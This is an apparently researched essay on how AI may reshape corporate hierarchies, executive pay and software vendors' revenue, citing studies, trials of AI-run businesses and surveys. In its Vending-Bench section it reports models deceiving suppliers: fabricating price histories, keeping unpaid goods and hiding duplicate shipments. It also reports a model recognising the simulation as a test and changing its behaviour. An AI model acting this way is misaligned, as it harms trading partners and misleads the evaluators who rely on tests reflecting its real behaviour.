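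How far the span can widen is the subject of Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. Alex Farach, who works at Microsoft, divides the time a manager spends on each subordinate into two parts. AI can shrink the routine part, such as chasing progress and passing on information. The other part consists of decisions that still need a person because they matter a great deal and nobody can cheaply try out the alternatives first. An editor, for example, has to decide whether to run a contested story even if AI drafts all the routine ones. Farach calls the time these decisions take the floor, f. If c₀ is the share of a manager's time that one subordinate took before AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how effective it is, then each subordinate now takes

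c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

and the largest possible span is 1/c. In his illustrations c₀ is 0.3, so a manager can supervise about three people without AI. With γ at 1 and K at 10, the span rises to about 37 if there is no floor. If the floor is 0.06, it rises only to about 12, and no amount of AI will take it past 17.

The floor also affects pay among the managers who remain. Farach assumes that a manager's pay rises with the size of the team. If one manager's unavoidable decisions take 5% of their time per subordinate and another's take 10%, they can eventually manage 20 and 10 people respectively. In his illustrations, the manager with the larger team earns 57% more. If every manager has the same floor, the pay gaps AI creates are temporary, because better managers reach the limit sooner and the others catch up. Inequality can also exceed its long-run level for a time. In one illustration,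 the Gini coefficient for managers' pay, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1, starts at 0 and reaches at least 0.279 before falling towards 0.228.

These results are theoretical, and Farach assumed the floors rather than measuring them in any company. The September 2026 version of the paper also corrects an earlier claim about how quickly inequality among managers grows. The model fixes how each team's output divides between the manager and the workers, so it can't show whether workers gain from having fewer managers. Its useful prediction is that spans should widen until they reach a limit, which depends on how many decisions companies are willing to leave to software. Some decisions need a person only because of law or custom, so the limit could move.

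Flattening is conditional in other models too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) finds that AI makes a shallower hierarchy the cheapest choice if the firm can remove a layer without raising its total costs, including the cost of mistakes.

### What has happened in companies

In a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year, according to *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many managers left or whether AI had anything to do with the cuts.

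The best attempt to connect the two is *Corporate Hierarchy* (2025), by Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud. Companies rarely publish full organization charts, so Ewens and Giroud reconstructed them from online résumés for 3,128 American public companies between 2016 and 2023. If people in a company often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks above A. If they move in both directions, the jobs are probably in the same layer. The average company had ten layers, and the number was falling.

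Ewens and Giroud compared changes in the number of layers at 1,491 of these companies with changes in the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. A rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 6% fewer layers, or roughly half a layer in a company with ten. The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and they say they had too little variation within companies for a strong test. A revised version, which covers 3,454 companies and 18.1 million employees, puts the average at six layers instead of ten. It still finds that companies flattened after adopting AI, but because the measured number of layers changed so much between versions, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

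Tania Babina and three co-authors found something similar with the same kind of job-advertisement data. According to Farach, firms that invested in AI moved to flatter structures with proportionally fewer mid-level and senior employees. The study dates from 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. Firms that now use agents for junior developers' tasks could instead end up with proportionally more mid-level and senior employees.

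Ordinary software can also reduce the need for managers. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) studied tools such as Jira, which software teams used to assign tasks and track progress before other departments adopted them. The study followed 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019, using more than 20 million online career profiles and 26 million job advertisements, and compared companies that adopted the tools with those that had not. After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by 3.2%. In a company with 1,000 managers and an unchanged headcount, that is 32 fewer managers. Job advertisements for non-managers used 5% to 7% more words associated with working independently.

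Gulati and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing technologies that mainly let a manager supervise more people from those that mainly reduce how much supervision people need. They argue that work-management tools mainly reduce the need for supervision, because colleagues can see each other's progress without asking a manager. AI could do both. A system that monitors everyone's output for the manager would also widen the span of control, but staff would have less freedom than before.

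*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about software development. The study followed 187,489 open-source developers for two years after GitHub released Copilot in June 2022. GitHub gave free access to developers whose projects passed a cut-off in a secret popularity ranking. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in how they work is probably due to Copilot.

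*Generative AI and Distributed Work* (2024), an earlier version of the study, estimates that among developers who qualified for free access, coding's share of activity rose by 12.4% (5.4 percentage points) and project management's share fell by 24.9% (10 percentage points). Both effects were strongest in the first year and then shrank, to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management.

The drop in project management is hard to reconcile with how few developers used Copilot. Free access raised the share who ever tried it from about 10% to 16%. Project management made up about 40% of activity without free access, so even if all the developers who tried Copilot had stopped doing it, the average would have fallen by about 6 points, not the estimated 10. The users may have been unusually active, or the two estimates may cover different periods, but the 24.9% figure deserves some caution.

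Project management here is also narrower than a manager's job. It covers handling bug reports, reviewing other people's code and assigning tasks, all of which the developers did themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies because people who can solve a problem alone have less need to coordinate. That is a reasonable inference from Garicano's model, but nobody in the study lost a management post. The shift was largest among less able developers, as Ide and Talamàs would predict for a tool that advises.

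Working alone has drawbacks too. Eastwood reports in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* that collaboration with other developers fell by nearly 80%. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the underlying study, told Eastwood he was concerned about a "retreat away from teamwork". Part of a manager's job is to get people to talk to each other, which could become more important if AI gives them fewer reasons to.

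Amazon set out to have fewer managers. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior leaders to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. A division with 1,000 managers and 6,000 other staff could meet that target by dismissing 131 managers or by moving 114 into non-management jobs. Moving them saves little money unless they also take a pay cut.

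Fortune (2025) described Amazon's removal of management layers as part of a push for a leaner structure ready for AI, but Jassy originally gave bureaucracy as the reason. He wrote that Amazon had grown quickly and added many managers, and that staff were holding meetings to prepare for other meetings. A company can have good reasons to remove managers without any new technology, and AI then gives it a more modern-sounding explanation. AI is a better explanation in Fortune's other example, a healthcare company where three people who oversee AI agents replaced a team of ten software engineers. The three now do something like a manager's work, though they have no staff.

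### Middle managers and the forecast of 1958

Predictions that computers would remove middle managers are almost as old as business computing. In their 1958 Harvard Business Review article "Management in the 1980's", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that what they named "information technology" would move planning from middle managers to top executives and their specialists. They expected many middle-management jobs to become more routine and lose status and pay, while the people at the top took on more of the creative work. They also expected large companies to centralize again.

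Some of this came true in particular companies, such as the Mrs. Fields cookie chain and Walmart, which both used computers to move decisions from shops to headquarters. But managers made up a growing share of American employment in the 1980s and for decades afterwards, despite well-publicized layoffs of middle managers. Some of the growth may have been in titles alone, since American employers can avoid paying overtime to some staff by calling them managers, and an "assistant manager" may not manage anyone.

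The forecast also overlooked differences between kinds of information technology. In later research summarized by Gulati and colleagues, companies that invested more in communication technology had more levels of management, possibly because workers ask managers more questions when asking is easy. Systems that gave people information directly had the opposite effect, and plant managers with such systems supervised more people. A coding agent gives its user information and can also report to the user's boss, so the historical record doesn't support a simple prediction that managers will either disappear or multiply.

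Growth is another reason managers survived. When demand rises or work becomes more complicated, companies add layers of management. Ewens and Giroud found that pharmaceutical companies had 2.5% to 4% more layers after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic than they would otherwise have had. If lower coding costs lead companies to build much more software, somebody will have to decide which systems to keep and how to fit them together. Those decisions could create new management work even as agents remove some of the existing work.

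Large American companies became flatter at the top in the late twentieth century. *The Flattening Firm*, a 2006 paper by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, examined data on about 300 of them from 1986 to 1999. Over that period, more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and there were fewer levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions. The data covered only the top of each company, so they don't show whether the total number of managers fell.

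Rajan and Wulf also found that lower-level managers in flatter companies had smaller salaries and bonuses than people in comparable posts in taller companies, and that pay rose more steeply towards the top. Stock and options made up a larger share of pay in flatter companies, so pay depended more on the company's results, as it does in a partnership. This is the closest historical evidence on who gains from flattening, and it points to the people near the top. It doesn't prove that flattening caused the differences, since companies that removed layers may have changed pay for other reasons.

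A comparison of whole companies suggests the opposite. Ewens and Giroud estimate that, among companies of similar size in the same industry, those with twice as many layers paid their chief executives about 29% more. The ratio of chief executive pay to median worker pay was also higher by about 23, compared with an average ratio of about 102. Companies with more layers may need to offer high pay at the top to motivate employees competing for promotion, or they may be harder to run. If the first explanation is right, removing layers could eventually lower the chief executive's pay. But this evidence compares different companies, so it doesn't show what happened to pay when a company removed layers.

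### Who gets the money saved on managers

In the company with 10,000 workers, doubling the span of control removed 1,092 managers. Suppose each manager cost the company $200,000 a year and each worker $120,000. The company would save about $218 million a year, or $21,800 per worker, before paying for the AI. Divided equally among the workers, that would be an 18% raise. Sharing out the pay of a chief executive who earns 281 times as much as a typical worker would give them a 2.8% raise. Replacing middle managers could therefore raise workers' pay by much more than replacing the chief executive, if the workers received the money.

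In the bargaining formula, the saving raises what each worker and the employer produce together after other costs. If the worker's bargaining share is 0.3 and neither side's fallback changes, the worker gets about $6,600 of the $21,800 and the employer gets the rest. The employer will pay some of its part to the remaining managers, who now run teams twice as large. If each of the 911 managers gets a raise of $40,000, those raises take $36 million of the employer's part, or a sixth of the total saving.

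Workers also lose chances of promotion, because many of them would have become managers. There are now 1,092 fewer management jobs, each paying $80,000 more than a worker earns. Spread across the workforce, that loss is about $8,700 a year per worker, which is more than the $6,600 raise. On these numbers, the average worker comes out ahead over a career only with a bargaining share above 0.4. Workers who never wanted to manage anyone gain, while ambitious junior staff lose. Ewens and Giroud found that companies with fewer layers do promote less from within and hire more from outside.

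Competition could give workers a larger share of the saving. A developer who needs little supervision is cheaper for every employer, so rivals should be willing to pay more for that person. But if many companies remove managers at once, some of the former managers will compete for the same jobs. The developers best placed to gain are experienced people who can direct agents and handle exceptions without help. Ide and Talamàs also expect these people to benefit most from autonomous AI.

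Workers may gain more freedom than money. The companies that Gulati and colleagues studied wanted staff who could work independently, and developers using Copilot spent more time coding, which open-source developers generally prefer to administration. Whether that freedom lasts depends on who receives the information that managers used to collect. Teams that receive it can run more of their own work, but if it goes to a dashboard at headquarters, workers may have less control over their work even with fewer bosses.

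None of these studies traces the money saved on managers into anyone's pay, but bargaining power and older evidence about flatter companies both suggest that fewer managers will usually mean more money for owners, top executives and the most skilled staff. The employer keeps the saving unless someone can make it give some up. Departing managers take no customers or equipment with them, and the remaining workers are no harder to replace than before. Ordinary workers would probably get a substantial share only where they own the company, have a union that bargains over staffing, or have skills that several employers want.

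## Whether software can take over an executive's job and pay

When a company cuts middle managers, the executives above them can expect to receive some of the savings, unless software replaces the executives too. Weatherby and Herzog think software could replace them, because executives mostly choose among options that other people have prepared. But a chief executive also analyses the business, persuades investors and customers, answers to courts and regulators, and decides who gets the other senior jobs. AI is much better at some of these tasks than others, and a company may be paying its chief executive for the ones AI does badly.

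### Analysis and advice

AI has had its best results in analysis. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4o, now an old model, ran a company in a simulation of the American car market. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, it competed with 344 people, a mix of students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the model beat them on profitability and market share. It coped badly with unpredictable events such as a pandemic, and Business Insider reported that the simulated board fired the model sooner than it fired the human players. Few of those players had probably had much experience running a large company, so the experiment is only a loose comparison with real chief executives.

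In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) gave the same business case to human boards and to a board of AI agents, and evaluators scored both on eight criteria. According to INSEAD, one of the two business schools involved, the AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusiveness and planning. The human boards lost focus, kept returning to the same points and overlooked data.

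A business case comes with the relevant documents, but real directors often have to find out what managers left out. The evaluators also scored only a discussion, since nobody carried out the decisions. Some owners are still interested in AI directors. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund announced that an AI system called SKAI would be a voting member of its board.

### Running a business

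Anthropic's Project Vend tested AI on a long series of real decisions. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The number of refunds tripled, and store credits doubled.

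A refund returns the whole price, so the new policy could easily have cost more than the old one. Suppose that on 100 sales at $10 each, Claudius used to give 50 discounts of $2 and five refunds, at a total cost of $150. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost rises to $170. The shop stopped losing money in most weeks, but Anthropic suspected this happened despite the AI chief executive. It gave more credit to the new tools and a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

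Cash, the AI manager, ran on the same model as Claudius, the agent it managed, and had many of the same blind spots. In Garicano's theory of the firm, a manager is useful for solving problems that the workers can't. But both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a third business experiment, involving a marketplace, by April 2026.

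Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, has since tested much newer models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the model's bank balance at the end of the year.

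In the first version of this test, which Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench*, every model had some runs that collapsed, for instance after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. By September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished the year with $15,515 on average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach the human estimate, though AI progress in other areas has been speeding up.

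Some of the models' success came from deceiving their suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real company whose chief executive did this could end up in court.

The simulation may also be becoming less reliable as a test. Claude Fable 5.2, which had beaten GPT-6 Astra on Cognition's coding test, came only 12th in the simulation in November. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recognized the simulation as a test and could reproduce details from the research paper about it. It treated complaints and bankrupt suppliers as possible traps, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It might take more risks in a business that it did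 not identify as a test.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), the agents had bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments, but they could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to sell something that people couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026, and all 15 lost money.

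| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. The losses matter less than the 12 sales, since few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either.

Two longer trials have gone no better. Andon Labs went from vending machines to AI-run shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000 and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described the agent as effectively the shop's chief executive. By August the shop had not made a profit, and Slashdot's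 *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a September report that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

The company's café in Stockholm has an AI manager called Mona. In its first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. An AI manager may draw no salary, but on many days the cost of running the AI equals or exceeds the café's takings (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

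Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. Small shops often fail under human owners. A large company would also give an AI chief executive a finance department and lawyers to catch its mistakes. Still, nobody has yet shown that an AI can run even a small real business at a profit for long without people stepping in.

### Persuading people and choosing staff

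These businesses mostly failed to win customers. A chief executive also has to win over regulators, staff and, as Morozov stressed, investors. Investors need to know that the chief executive can make commitments on the company's behalf. An AI agent could do that only if the board had agreed to honour whatever the agent promised.

Executives also have to resist persuasion. During a vote on what to call Project Vend's AI chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius then announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the shop's new chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to overrule it.

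Hiring and firing give executives much of their power over other people's careers. Luna recruited the shop's staff, but it was slow to fire an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training until people at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

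Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, so Luna has less power over them than a human owner would. A large company could give an AI more authority, but its managers would have to accept instructions from software, and they could often obstruct plans that threatened their own jobs.

### What executives say about replacing themselves

Many chief executives rate AI's chances of doing their job higher than these trials suggest. In 2023 the online-course company edX and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 top executives, including 500 chief executives. HCAMag's *Half of CEOs believe much of their role should be replaced* reported that 49% of the chief executives thought AI should take over most or all of their role. Fortune (2023) reported the same finding as a belief that AI could do so, a much weaker claim.

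In a later survey by the consulting firm AND Digital, reported by Futurism, 43% of business leaders in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands said AI could take their job as chief executive. In other surveys, larger shares of chief executives thought AI could do some of their colleagues' work. Half of those in a 2025 survey for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, thought AI could replace three or four members of their executive team for strategic planning, according to Fortune (2025). In a poll cited by Yakubovich and colleagues, 94% of 500 chief executives said AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors.

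All three companies that ran or commissioned the surveys sell training, consulting or software that worried executives might buy. By 2026 the worry had shifted to failed AI projects. TechObserver's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* reports that 78% of the 900 chief executives in Dataiku's survey that year said they could lose their jobs by the end of the year if an AI project failed. The share confident about using AI agents on a large scale had fallen from 41% to 31% in a year. These executives expected to take the blame for AI's mistakes, which gives boards a reason to keep a human in the post.

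### Why a company needs human directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Under section 141(a), the board manages the company or directs those who do. A company's charter can transfer those powers, but only to another "person or persons", and software is not a legal person. British law requires every company to have at least one human director.

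The requirement gives shareholders and courts someone to hold responsible. Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and a court can make them pay damages for breaking either one. A program has no money to pay damages. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a short oral presentation. Directors who approved whatever an AI proposed without looking into it would run a similar risk. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

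The Delaware law sets far fewer rules for chief executives. Section 142 leaves officers' titles and duties to a company's bylaws and board. But the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded shares, or people doing equivalent jobs, to certify its financial reports. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

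A board could therefore let software make most of the decisions, but it would still need people to review and sign for them. The law requires companies to fill those posts, but it doesn't keep the pay high. Outside directors at America's largest companies typically accept their legal duties for a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Someone who signed for an AI's decisions full time would probably want more, but could cost far less than a chief executive does now.

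### Two theories of executive pay

Economists disagree about why chief executives earn so much, and the two main theories have different implications for AI. According to one, companies are competing for scarce talent. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier made the best-known case for it in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). A slightly better decision is worth far more to a large company than to a small one, so the largest companies outbid the rest for the best executives. With Gabaix and Landier's estimates, the pay of an executive whose company has the market value S is proportional to

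R^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

where R is the market value of a typical large company. A company eight times as large as another pays twice as much, and if every company becomes six times as large, pay rises sixfold. Both the value of large American companies and their chief executives' pay did rise about sixfold between 1980 and 2003.

In this theory, pay depends on how much better an executive is than the next candidate. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and the best candidate would add 0.02% more to its value each year than the runner-up. The company can afford to pay the best candidate up to $10 million a year more. If AI gives every candidate the same analysis and halves the difference between them, that premium falls to $5 million. If AI also doubles the company's value, the premium returns to $10 million. AI could even raise executives' pay if they differ more in the remaining work, such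 as persuading investors, than in the analysis AI takes over.

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried offered the other main explanation in *Pay without Performance* (2004), which is that chief executives have power over the boards that set their pay. Directors often owe their seats to the chief executive and have little to gain from a fight over pay, so the main limit is how much outrage it would cause among shareholders and the public. If Bebchuk and Fried are right, a chief executive could hand every task to software and keep the income, because the board wouldn't switch to the cheaper alternative.

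There is evidence for both the power theory of executive pay and the theory that competition for talent sets it. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2001 that oil companies' chief executives earned more when the world oil price rose, although they had done nothing to raise it. Across American companies, pay depended less on this kind of luck where a large shareholder sat on the board, as the power theory predicts. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks later found that executives' pay hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, even though companies were growing. Competition for talent therefore fits the decades after 1980 better than earlier ones.

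The earlier bargaining example, in which good software cut a chief executive's pay from $22.5 million to $7.5 million, assumed that the board was willing to use the software. A board is most likely to be willing when a large shareholder is watching it. Pay has not yet fallen, and neither theory implies that it should while AI still struggles to run a shop. Median pay for chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was $17.7 million in 2025, up 5.9% from the year before (Batish, 2026, *2026 Equilar*).

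### Who would instruct the AI

One of Herzog's commenters objected that whoever chooses and instructs the AI is the real executive, and Andon Market illustrates the point. Andon Labs set the goal, provided the money, signed the lease and stepped in when an employee kept arriving late. Yet in an interview with Sherwood News, the AI, Luna, accepted the description "de facto CEO" and called its contacts at Andon Labs a board of advisers.

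Shareholders already elect directors, and they could also vote on which system runs the company, whether it should aim for profit this year or in ten years, and how much risk it may take. This could work well in a company with only one or a few owners, such as a firm owned by an investment fund. In a workers' cooperative, the staff would make these choices.

Choosing a system would be harder in a large public company, where most shareholders own too little stock to make studying the options worthwhile. Suppose the best system would make the company worth $50 million more than the second best. A shareholder with 5% of the stock would gain $2.5 million from choosing well, but one with 0.001% would gain only $500, which hardly pays for a day's research. Small shareholders would probably vote on a proposal somebody else had written, and its author would have much of the power a chief executive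 has now.

The person in charge of the AI could have that power without earning a chief executive's income. If many people could write good instructions for the AI, the board could easily replace anyone who asked for too much pay. The person in charge would then earn a fortune only by being unusually good at the work or by controlling the board.

Employees have little say in whether software takes over an executive's job or pay unless they own shares or sit on the board. Some developers who had reportedly lost their jobs in an "AI Transformation" built an AI that could replace the chief executive, according to TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic*. But only a board could put such a system in charge.

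### How much money there is to share

*CEOs are hugely expensive. Why not automate them?* (Dunn, 2023), published in the New Statesman, made a cost argument like Nolan's. On the latest figures, the saving per employee is still small. If a company with 50,000 employees stopped paying its chief executive the median of $17.7 million and divided the money equally, each employee would get $354 a year. That is about 0.4% of the $89,744 that the median employee of an S&P 500 company earned in 2025, according to Batish.

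The table compares this with other sums the same company might share. It assumes that the company makes $2 billion a year in profit, has shares worth $50 billion, and pays nine other top executives $5 million each.

| What the employees share | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's salary alone | $1.3 million | $26 a year |
| All of the chief executive's pay | $17.7 million | $354 a year |
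| The pay of all ten top executives | $62.7 million | $1,254 a year |
| The company's profit | $2 billion | $40,000 a year |
| A tenth of the company's shares | $5 billion | $100,000, once |

Salary is only a small part of what a chief executive receives. In Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026), the median stock award is $10.9 million. Ending a chief executive's stock awards would immediately leave the other shareholders with a slightly larger part of the company. Employees would gain only if the company gave the stock to them instead.

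A few executives receive so much stock that an equal share of it would change each employee's life. Tesla's 2025 award to Elon Musk had a reported value of $132.3 billion, or about $1.3 million each if divided among 100,000 people. Musk gets the full amount only if Tesla meets very ambitious targets for its market value and operations. At an ordinary large company, an employee who owned $10,000 of its stock would gain $400 from a 4% rise in the share price, which is more than an equal share of the chief executive's annual pay would provide.

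## Who gets the money when software becomes cheap to make

Most companies pay other firms for software, and dropping a vendor is much easier than replacing a chief executive. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year to license a program. With coding agents, its own staff could build and maintain a replacement for $200,000 a year, with $150,000 going to staff time and $50,000 to AI fees. Dropping the license would save the company $300,000 a year.

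### Following the $300,000

Shareholders get the $300,000 unless someone else can claim it. The staff who build the tool receive their usual salaries, and an employer normally owns what its employees make at work. The staff could ask for a share if nobody else knew how to maintain the tool. Customers get the money if competitors make the same saving and all the companies cut their prices. If competitors still pay for the licence, the company can keep its prices the same.

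The AI company could also raise its fee. Building the software is cheaper than licensing it as long as the AI costs less than $350,000, so an AI company with no competitors could take nearly the whole saving.

The vendor would probably lower its price to keep the customer, because another copy of a finished program costs very little. Suppose serving this customer costs the vendor $50,000 a year. The vendor would accept any price above that, and the customer would pay up to $200,000 to avoid building its own program. If they split the difference, the new licence costs $125,000. The table shows how each party's yearly income changes, in thousands of dollars.

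| What happens | Vendor's revenue | AI company's revenue | Staff | Customers | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds the tool | −500 | +50 | 0 | 0 | +300 |
| The staff also win 30% of the saving | −500 | +50 | +90 | 0 | +210 |
| Competitors build too, and prices fall | −500 | +50 | 0 | +300 | 0 |
| The AI company triples its fee | −500 | +150 | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| The vendor cuts its price to $125,000 | −375 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +375 |

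The company does best in the last row, where it builds nothing and the vendor cuts its price. Coding agents can therefore cost vendors a lot of money even if no one writes a replacement. The price cut also wastes the least for the economy as a whole, because building uses $200,000 of time and computing to replace something that costs $50,000 to supply.

Suppose a self-employed developer builds the tool and sells it, spending the same time and AI fees. A company that could build it for $200,000 won't pay more than that, so the developer earns at most $150,000 for a year's work after AI fees. A company with nobody who could build it would otherwise have to buy the $500,000 licence. If the two sides agree on a price halfway between $200,000 and $500,000, the company pays $350,000 and the developer earns $300,000 after AI fees.

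The developer can earn more by selling the same tool to several companies, but will keep that extra income only if something stops others from selling a similar one. If each extra customer costs $20,000 a year to support, ten customers paying $100,000 each bring in $770,000 after expenses. If nothing stops them, other developers with the same agents can copy the tool, and competition could push the price down to about $38,000. The developer would then be back at $150,000, and each customer would save $462,000.

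### Software vendors

In early 2026, investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply instead of buying them from vendors. The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and April, according to the Reuters report *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). By early October the index was up 5% for the year, and analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow by 20.6% in 2026, up from 13.8% in March.

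Some vendors did not share in the recovery. In late November, هيربرت (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the software index was slightly down for the year again. Shares in Adobe and Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had fallen by more than 30%, and shares in Intuit, which makes the accounting program QuickBooks, had fallen by 58%. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72% and 89%.

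Revenue at the losing companies was still growing. Salesforce's rose by 13% to $11.6 billion in the quarter to October 31 (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Growth would have been about 8% without the $470 million from Informatica, a data company that Salesforce had bought. Salesforce's shares fell when it forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). Intuit's revenue grew by 12% in the same three months (24/7 Wall St., *Intuit Q1 2027*, 2026).

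A small drop in expected growth can cause a large fall in a share price. A common rule of thumb values a share at next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If a share will pay $1, investors require 9% and they expect growth of 5%, it is worth $25. If they come to expect growth of only 3%, it is worth $16.67, a third less, even if the company has lost no customers. By the same formula, a 58% fall would mean that investors had come to expect the payout to shrink slightly every year.

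Nobody receives the money when a share price falls. Shareholders, including employees with stock, are poorer on paper, but the vendor's customers have the same bills as before. Money reaches customers only when they pay less for software. In *Will the AI revolution be democratized?* (2026), the sociologist Jerry Davis imagines a business owner asking Claude for a free replica of QuickBooks. Yet QuickBooks Online Accounting's revenue grew by 20% in the quarter to July, partly because Intuit charged more, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q4 2026* (2026). A vendor would find it hard to raise prices if its customers could easily build a replacement.

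Revenue can rise even as a vendor loses customers. If it loses 5% of its customers and charges the rest 12% more, its revenue rises by 6.4%. Customers with long contracts also keep paying for some time after deciding to leave, so renewal rates are a better early warning than revenue.

Intuit's weaker products are in more trouble. It sold 2% fewer units of its tax program TurboTax, and in November it agreed to sell Mailchimp, which sends marketing emails, for about $3.68 billion. It had paid roughly $12 billion for Mailchimp in 2021. Software companies in general were expensive that year, so AI doesn't explain the whole drop in Mailchimp's price.

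### What vendors sell besides code

A licence also buys maintenance, security and someone to hold responsible. Suppose a home-made tool has a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs $4 million. That adds $200,000 a year to its expected cost and cuts the saving in the example from $300,000 to $100,000. A vendor spreads the cost of preventing such failures over thousands of customers, and its contract may entitle them to compensation, usually up to a limit. The gains at security companies suggest that customers value such protection more now that attackers also have AI.

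Data and distribution are harder to copy than code. A payroll vendor may know what thousands of firms pay for a job, and a new program can't reproduce that data. QuickBooks is useful partly because so many accountants already know it. According to Herbert, investors regained confidence in vendors because they decided that large customer bases and private data would protect these companies.

The newsroom tools that Chua built at Semafor needed no salesperson or contract. A house-style checker can fail without much harm. Vendors of such simple tools have little to sell besides the code, while vendors of payroll, security or hospital systems have much more to sell.

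Better agents could weaken some of these advantages, since agents can also test and maintain software. One strategist quoted by Jose expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding more of a threat.

### Outsourcing firms, platforms and app stores

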